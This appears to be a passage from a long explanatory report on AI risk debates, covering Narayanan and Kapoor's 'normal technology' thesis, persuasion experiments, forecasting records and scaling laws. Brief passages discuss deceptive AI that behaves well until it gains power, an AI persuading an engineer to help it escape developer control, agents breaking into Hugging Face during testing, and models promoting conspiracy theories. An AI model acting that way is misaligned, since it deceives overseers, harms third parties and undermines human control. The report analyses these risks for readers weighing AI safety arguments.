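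Mathematics now looks like another exception. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years before Alpöge and Claude did, and it is hard to believe that they were already close to the limit of what was possible, even if the proof can be described as the work of a person with a tool.

### How people would keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods from other branches of engineering to having a person approve every action an AI system takes. Reviewers would soon approve everything without checking, or their company would lose business to a less careful one. Instead, a company can give an agent access only to the files it needs, make its actions easy to undo, and install cut-offs that stop it when it behaves oddly. A simpler and more reliable system can monitor a more capable one. They predict that supervising AI and specifying what it should do will make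 up a growing share of human work, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that companies will do much of this safety work out of self-interest. Among the firms developing self-driving cars, Waymo was the most cautious and came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. The paper gives social media as a counterexample. Its harms are hard to trace to a particular product, so neither customers nor regulators punished the companies much. Some uses of AI will probably be like self-driving cars in this respect, and others like social media.

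The same reasoning leads Narayanan and Kapoor to call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system's aims diverge disastrously from its owner's, a speculative risk. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned long before anyone trusted it with something important. This is a sensible answer to Bostrom's paperclip maker if a system's faults show up early, but it is less convincing about a system that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect it.

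"AI as Normal Technology" leaves military AI out of its analysis because military AI's capabilities are secret and its dynamics unusual. This is a large omission, because an army that fears a faster enemy has a strong reason to let machines make decisions and, unlike a company, has no customers to lose.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger lies in how people use AI, so they oppose policies that limit who can build it, such as licences for powerful models, export controls on chips, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think such limits cannot be enforced, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. They also think the limits would do harm. If only a few companies could build powerful models, those companies would gain a great deal of power, and any flaw in one of their models would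 be shared by thousands of products.

"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. In email fraud, for example, a model asked to draft a persuasive message can't distinguish a marketing department from a thief, so refusing such requests would either block honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. Email filters and secure browsers work regardless of who wrote the message. The paper similarly recommends guarding against engineered pathogens by restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment.

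Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of these policies would be dangerous if their view is wrong. Releasing open-weight models spreads power and helps defenders, but nobody can recall a model afterwards if it proves dangerous. Other measures would help in either case, such as early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. For the contested policies, they recommend that governments proceed cautiously and prepare to change course.

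Some readers who like the general approach think it is too mild. Paul Ohm, in a June 2026 review for the law journal Jotwell, wrote that Narayanan and Kapoor rely too heavily on resilience and say too little about the companies whose power AI will reinforce.

### The predictions and the results so far

Several of the essay's predictions are definite enough to compare with evidence:

- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.
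- It will not meaningfully outperform them at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections.
- Its economic effects will be gradual, and will take decades to unfold.
- More and more human work will consist of specifying and supervising what AI does.

**Persuasion.** Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 19,000 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In most of them, someone in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics in advance and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved ratings 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

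The AI systems won largely by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. Speed seems to make a large difference in written persuasion, although Narayanan and Kapoor had written that it makes little difference outside tasks like chess.

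Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, though, concerns persuading people to act against their own interests. The closest test gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such tests when discussing an earlier experiment with a £20 bonus. They pointed out that people often give to charity willingly, so a donation does not show that AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. The objection is fair, and the test does not refute their prediction as worded. But they based the prediction on the belief that human persuaders are already near the limit of what anyone can achieve, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results make that belief hard to maintain.

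The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was undetectable.

It is also unclear how often persuasive conversations would happen outside an experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 American voters use a chatbot for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against each user's opinion of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points.

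Much of the difference arose because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks only a third of the users had seen it mentioned, so Velez and colleagues added suggested topics and an economics story to the chatbot's home page. By the end, 40% had still not seen it mentioned. But this cannot explain the whole difference, and passing remarks evidently also persuade less than a sustained argument. On a broader measure of opinion, the eight weeks of use had about a tenth of the effect of the single conversation. If that effect came entirely from the 60% who did see the subject mentioned, the effect on them was still only about a sixth of the single conversation's.

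This is the pattern Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, in which an ability that is impressive in tests has little effect in ordinary use. The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that there is no evidence of AI's persuasive power outside experiments. In experiments, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, as reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. But an AI system seeking help to escape its developers' control might need to convince only one engineer, and average effects on thousands of voters reveal little about whether it could.

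Persuasion also depends on what developers allow. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much less able to mislead, though a propagandist would presumably leave that instruction out. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories, which suggests that safeguards inside a model can be more effective than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

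Narayanan and Kapoor think that chance decides much of what happens in politics, and that a well-trained human team with simple tools can already predict nearly everything that is predictable. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the "AI 2027" scenario, replies that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasts, so he sees no reason to think they have reached the limit of what can be predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they meant people with polls, data and computers, whose abilities keep improving.

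The Forecasting Research Institute, which gives AI models and people the same forecasting questions, reported in 2026 that the best models had overtaken the median member of the public. They were still about 20% behind superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Extrapolating the trend, the institute estimated that the models would catch up around the middle of 2027. Those figures predate the models released in the autumn.

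The prediction had not failed when the institute reported, but the margin was shrinking. A tie would not refute the prediction, since Narayanan and Kapoor said only that AI would not do meaningfully better. The models' scores in the years after a tie will be more informative. If chance sets the limit, they should level off close to the superforecasters' scores. If they keep improving at the same rate, human forecasters were never near the limit.

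Surveys from August 2024 found that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison counts someone who tries a free chatbot once a week as equal to someone who bought an expensive computer. Workers used AI for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. In his slides, Narayanan puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points.

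Figures for particular professions can mislead in the same way. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors reported using AI, but that use included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% in 2023. The newer figure is two years old, so both are weak evidence of how doctors use the models of late 2026.

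Even heavy use of AI may achieve little if work stalls at the next obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier technologies had already made fast, while bottlenecks such as regulation remain. In science, AI might produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them, which would move the bottleneck to testing and checking. But if AI later speeds up the experiments too, the delay may be short.

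Software gives some early support to the prediction about supervision. Hong and colleagues found that people at Epoch AI would have had to check and correct the models' output. It is too early to tell whether this work will last or will end when the models become reliable.

### The main replies, and the authors' answers

AI may shorten the delays that held back earlier technologies because it can help with its own adoption. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but AI can write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and train the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of the remaining obstacles lie outside AI systems, so designing those systems better cannot remove them. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, experiments on people take time, and institutions can resist improvement for decades. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century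 technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

Both sides have a point, but how much of one varies by industry. Programmers, who can test AI's work immediately and don't need a regulator's permission, adopted it within a few years. Hospitals are adopting it more slowly, for reasons that better models won't remove. An average for the whole economy doesn't show this difference.

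A more serious objection is that AI could cause a disaster before it is widely adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in a test environment, and no customer had entrusted them with any work. The damage was limited, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that the remedy is better computer security, which they already recommend. Still, the incident shows that slow adoption doesn't protect people from harms that AI causes before it is deployed.

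Someone can agree that AI will most probably be a normal technology and still worry about a 10% chance that it won't, just as a family can buy fire insurance while thinking it very unlikely that their house will burn down. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such percentages have no sound basis, because no reference class exists for an AI catastrophe and experts' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that would help whichever view is right.

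Narayanan and Kapoor use the outside view selectively. They treat earlier technologies as a reference class for how fast AI will spread, but deny that there is one for how badly it could go wrong. This is defensible, since economists have studied how several technologies spread and nobody has studied an AI catastrophe. But the lack of a reference class leaves the size of the risk unknown, so it justifies distrusting numerical estimates of the risk but not treating the risk as small.

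In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the risk of catastrophic misalignment to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements showed which. They hope that research will likewise show whether the danger from AI is real. But unlike an asteroid's path, the danger from AI also depends on what companies and governments decide in the meantime.

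Critics also complain that "normal" now covers almost anything. The essay describes a future in which AI is far more advanced than today and most people's jobs have changed beyond recognition. Narayanan summed up the outlook for work as "everything will change yet mostly stay the same". In the guide, he and Kapoor accept that the word misled some readers and write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title. Their core claim is that capability leads to social effects only through a long chain of events, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They describe this claim as very weak, almost a tautology.

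That defence leaves a claim too weak to support much reassurance. Only the stronger claims, that the chain will take decades and that control "doesn't even seem particularly hard", would justify worrying less. Ohm instead defends the label because he thinks it puts the burden of proof on those who expect the coming decades to be unlike anything in the history of technology. This seems right for predictions about the economy, but less obviously right for safety, where engineers usually expect the builder of a new reactor or aircraft to show that it is safe.

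The guide was still the latest of the works Ohm reviewed in June 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor planned to finish a book on the subject in late 2026 and publish it in 2027.

### Where the two sides agree, and what would separate them

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to increase indefinitely, and they acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. Not all of their opponents insist on a sudden break. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a debate in which Kapoor and Eli Lifland, another co-author of "AI 2027", agreed that AGI will not come overnight. Lifland also granted that Kapoor's slower forecast was plausible.

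Most news about AI cannot settle the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis, because it concerns what happens after a model exists. Weak productivity figures don't settle it either, because people who expect abrupt change later also expect modest effects before it.

In a debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra in *Asterisk* magazine, Narayanan said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would change his mind considerably. OpenAI now advertises GPT-6 Astra for much of what such an assistant would do. But Hong found that no model met the standard for an employee, which suggests that Narayanan's condition is not yet clearly met.

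A better test would be to measure how long it takes, in fields where mistakes can do serious harm, such as medicine or law, to get from the first AI system that fully meets professional standards to routine use without close supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor's account implies a long delay while organisations and laws adjust. If it took only two or three years in several such fields, with little reorganisation, the comparison with electricity would have failed. If it took twenty years, they would be right about the economy.

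Even then, Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about safety, because a dangerous system might emerge inside a laboratory while hospitals were still revising their procedures. The evidence to look for is much faster progress once AI systems do most of the work of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect such automation to produce superintelligence, but they concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

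## Forecasts of AI progress compared with results

People have been forecasting human-level machines for about seventy years, and the early forecasts were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. No computer beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, nearly thirty years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation.

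They were optimistic because programs of the time could already prove theorems in logic and solve algebra problems, which most people find hard. It seemed likely that seeing and walking, which people find easy, would soon follow, but these turned out to be much harder for machines. Early programs also worked largely by trying out possibilities, and the number of possibilities grows quickly as a problem gets longer. With ten options at every step, a three-step problem has a thousand possible solutions and a ten-step problem has ten billion.

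The mathematician James Lighthill made this criticism in a 1973 report for a British research council, and Britain then withdrew most of its support for AI research. The American military also cut its funding in the 1970s. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists, but most of it was gone by the end of the decade because the systems were expensive to maintain and failed on unfamiliar cases. Researchers call these collapses "AI winters". They are the best evidence from AI's history for critics who distrust confident predictions about the field.

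### Forecasts that were too slow

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict how AI would score on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% just before the 2022 deadline, close to the score they had predicted for three years later.

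Steinhardt himself had expected even slower progress than the forecasters did. On two of the four benchmarks, the result fell outside the range the forecasters had considered 90% likely. Progress was slower than they expected on only one, which tested whether a model could still recognise images altered to fool it. The slower progress there is worrying because none of the other benchmarks measured how well a system withstands attack.

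### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Steinhardt's contest covered only four benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and others were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and tried to persuade those who disagreed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers offered cash prizes and hoped that combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce good predictions that both groups accepted.

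According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while domain experts put it at 3%. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe of any kind by 2100 at 9%, and experts put it at 20%. The groups did not converge, and few people changed their minds, even after months of discussion with a financial incentive to listen to each other.

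The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions whose answers were known by the middle of 2025. Four of these questions were about AI's performance on tests: MATH; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics; QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

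| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four outcomes. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the outcomes are closely related, because a better way of training models tends to raise scores on every test. Each group therefore made something closer to one large mistake about the speed of AI progress than four separate ones.

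Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have known something about AI that the superforecasters did not, or specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field.

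Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat extending the trend.

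### Whether the better forecasters worried more

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of various long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the forecasters with the best short-range records had also given similar estimates of the risk of extinction, there would be some reason to trust those estimates.

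This result supports neither side. It does not show that the low estimates were right or that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-range questions. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which would make any correlation with skill hard to detect. Forecasters who correctly predict a test score in 2025 can also still be wrong about whether people will control a much more capable system in 2060.

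In an earlier analysis, participants who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk, according to Longterm Wiki. The organisers used this skill as a substitute for accuracy on questions that nobody can check for decades. But someone can be good at guessing what other people think about extinction without knowing anything about how likely it is.

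The four AI questions are more relevant to the dispute, but they don't settle it either. A superforecaster who gave AI a low chance of causing extinction partly because they expected it to develop slowly should now raise that estimate, but one who expected rapid progress and thought people would keep control has no reason to. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

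### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress that year, and 421 did. They were mostly early in their careers, and many worked in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. One would have expected this group to be more likely than most to overestimate AI. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

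| Measure | Starting point | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
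| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Respondents predicted benchmark results well. Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so accuracy on benchmarks did little to show whose long-range view was better.

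Revenue was the largest surprise. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents had assumed that revenue would double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI's models would reach "high" on the company's 2023 scale for helping people to create biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological threats, but they did. Many had argued that AI would struggle to invent new kinds of threat, which may be true, but they underestimated how much it could help people with only basic training.

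These respondents had volunteered, mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a more carefully chosen group of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hardest problems on a programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast was clearly too low, but by less than these percentages suggest. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together already solved three, so GPT-5.2's five correct answers were only two more.

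The panel has since modestly raised its expectations of AI. In April and May 2026, its members again rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The most common expert view is still that AI will resemble electricity, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but the average expert gave a 35% chance that it would be at least as important as agriculture.

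Experts in the survey expected the best model to have a time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The time horizon here is the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. A new Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of when AI will match humans are the hardest to score because their deadlines lie in the future. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed them for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In a large survey of AI researchers in 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The date for the full automation of human labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

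The second date is still 69 years after the first, which is odd. Employers and laws take time to adjust, but it is hard to see why people would go on doing most jobs for two generations after machines could do every task better. Sarma and colleagues also report that rewording the question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. The dates are therefore better evidence of how opinion is changing than of when the forecast events will happen.

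Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have nearly all moved towards earlier dates. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now, so good forecasts should move later about as often as they move earlier. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters adjusted too slowly. But the methods are not fully independent, because forecasters all see the same news. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys of researchers and may account for much of the 13-year change.

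The expert panel's date for AGI is later than many of these. In 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it comes this century. The panel counts a system as AGI if it outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all their non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much. Once the 20% chance of no agreement this century is included, the probability of agreement reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Nobody can yet tell which group is better calibrated because, as Sarma and colleagues note, too few forecasts have been resolved.

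### When the trend itself changes

Simple trends have often beaten individual judgment, so a forecaster might extend a trend instead of relying on experts. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, makes this possible by combining many benchmarks into one score. Models that do not reason at length before answering had been improving by 6 points a year, but since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

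Someone extending the older trend line from September 2024 would have expected a score of about 146 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, this was also above the newer, faster trend as it stood before GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026, and at 14 points a year the best score would have reached about 168 by November. By this rough calculation, Fable 5.2 was around five months ahead of the faster trend. Individual scores are uncertain by several points, so this one result could be partly noise.

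The change in 2024 was the more serious problem for forecasters. Extending a trend gives accurate forecasts until somebody finds a better method, and forecasters can't tell from the trend when that will happen. A high overall score also doesn't indicate how well a model does ordinary office work, as Hong's tests of the index's top two models showed. Specific abilities can also appear much more suddenly than the index rises.

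### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof with Claude in November 2026 is a good test of forecasting, because people had predicted when the Riemann hypothesis would be settled. Most of these forecasts were on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. The median date in July 2025 was April 2044, according to a list of related questions beside casens's *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021). It was still in the 2040s in July 2026. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that the median was 2035 only days before the announcement. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested 2050 a month earlier.

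The Metaculus forecast was not quite as bad as its median suggests. In July 2025 the forecasters gave about a one in four chance that an answer would come before June 2030, so a proof in 2026 was unlikely but conceivable. Volunteers also don't update their forecasts every day. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that their true expectation in November was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

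Few of these forecasts were specifically about AI. One was *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, a market on Manifold, where people bet with play money. In February 2026 it gave a 20% chance to a proof by people and AI together, 3% to a proof by AI alone and 75% to no proof. So few people bet that these figures are weak evidence of informed opinion. AI did no better at predicting its own success. When somebody asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

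Forecasters gave AI much better odds on the broader class of problem, the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each in 2000. In July 2025, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%. That November, Metaculus forecasters gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next one, in answer to a question from isinlor (2020). The expert panel was more cautious, even though its forecast also covered solutions in which AI only gave substantial help. It gave a 20% chance by 2030, according to Aigazine, and 60% by 2040.

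Events with a 31% or 38% chance happen often, so these forecasts were not clearly wrong. But AI did more than narrowly meet the deadline. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that in early September 2026, OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". OpenAI said the agents needed about 88 hours (Willison, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). On 6 October, the company announced 722 manuscripts that each solved a well-known open problem, including a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters had six weeks to take account of this and still expected to wait until 2035.

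This was partly because they could not see the most important evidence. Alpöge was using a Claude model that Anthropic had not released, and dates the finished proof to 16 November, four days before the announcement. During those four days, the public was forecasting something that had already happened. Anyone outside the leading companies who tries to predict AI's progress has the same difficulty.

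Alternatively, the problem may have been easier than mathematicians had thought, in which case the proof would reveal less about AI. Soares accepts the point but replies that much more efficient ways to build AI might also be easier to find than people think. The other results that autumn also suggest that the proof was not a fluke. But people can overcorrect after a surprise. Within about a week, prediction markets' estimate of the chance that P versus NP, another Millennium Prize Problem, would be solved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the change an overreaction.

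Some of the forecasts may not yet count as wrong under their own rules. The Clay Institute has called the proof historic but is withholding the prize until mathematicians understand it and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). The Manifold question about people and AI requires publication in a prestigious journal. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires journal publication and an AI that worked on its own. Its median in June 2026 was December 2035. Forecasts with such conditions depend partly on how quickly mathematicians review proofs, so the Metaculus question could stay open for years after computers have checked the proof.

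### Errors in the other direction

Forecasters have also expected too much of AI, most often when they predicted what people would do with it. Hinton's forecast about radiologists is one example. Another is Elon Musk's prediction in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla did not start even a small service until 2025, and it began with an employee in each car. Respondents to the survey for 2025 expected public concern about technology to reach about three times its actual level, and some thought it would rise sharply as people lost jobs to AI.

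In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. The abilities grow faster than they are put to use, he says, because a company that wants to expand has to deal with regulations city by city. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption. AI companies' revenue fits it less well, because it grew much faster than even enthusiasts expected. But customers can pay for AI long before they reorganise their work around it, so high revenue is compatible with a slow effect on productivity.

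Since 2021, forecasts of what AI can do have erred mostly by predicting too little progress, while forecasts of its effects on society have erred in both directions. The tendency to underestimate AI's abilities is real but easy to exaggerate, because people are more likely to write about a startling result than about a forecast that was roughly right. Many of the misses also concern mathematics and programming, where developers can train models especially well because a computer can check the answers. The tendency was also much weaker among respondents to the survey for 2025, who already expected rapid progress.

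Moving every predicted date earlier would be a mistaken way to correct for this. In 1970 the record would have supported moving every date later, and a forecaster who was still doing so in 2021 would have predicted the MATH results even less accurately than Steinhardt's professionals. But for safety, predicting an ability too late is the more serious error, because developers and governments may have no safeguards ready when it arrives. This is why Grey and Segerie include unpredictability among the factors that make every other risk from AI worse.

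## Abilities that appear without warning as models grow

Before developers finish training a large model, they can often make very accurate forecasts of its average error in predicting text. They are much worse at forecasting which tasks it will be able to do. Safety depends mostly on particular abilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping somebody make a virus, and developers can infer little about any one of them from the average error.

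### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that links a model's performance to the resources its developers used in training. The usual version for computing power is:

L(C) = L0 + a·C^(-b)

- L(C) is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next word of text it has not seen. If the model gave the actual next word a probability of one half, that word adds one bit of error. If it gave the word a probability of one quarter, the word adds two.
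- C is the amount of computing that went into training.
- L0 is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited computing power. Even a perfect predictor cannot know whether a stranger's next word after "my sister's name is" will be Anna or Ruth.
- a is the size of the avoidable error when C equals 1, in whatever unit the researchers chose.
- b determines how fast the avoidable error shrinks as C grows.

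According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted this formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, the company used the fitted curve to accurately predict the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) estimates that L0 is about 0.92 bits per word and b is about 0.12 for that curve.

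With those values, a model with a loss of 1.92 bits has 1 bit of avoidable error. Ten times the computing power would reduce the avoidable error to 0.76 bits, and a hundred times would reduce it to 0.58, for total losses of 1.68 and 1.50. Halving the avoidable error would take about 320 times the computing power.

The formula holds only for a consistent and well-adjusted training method. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 268 million weights. They saw no law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. They also rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, but only if they were trained on the same data.

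A more basic limit is that L is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose that one word in a million is the answer to a three-digit sum. If a model went from hopeless to perfect at these sums and saved 10 bits on each answer, its loss would fall by only 0.00001 bits, too little to notice. The formula doesn't predict commercial value either. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although the model had improved in line with scaling laws.

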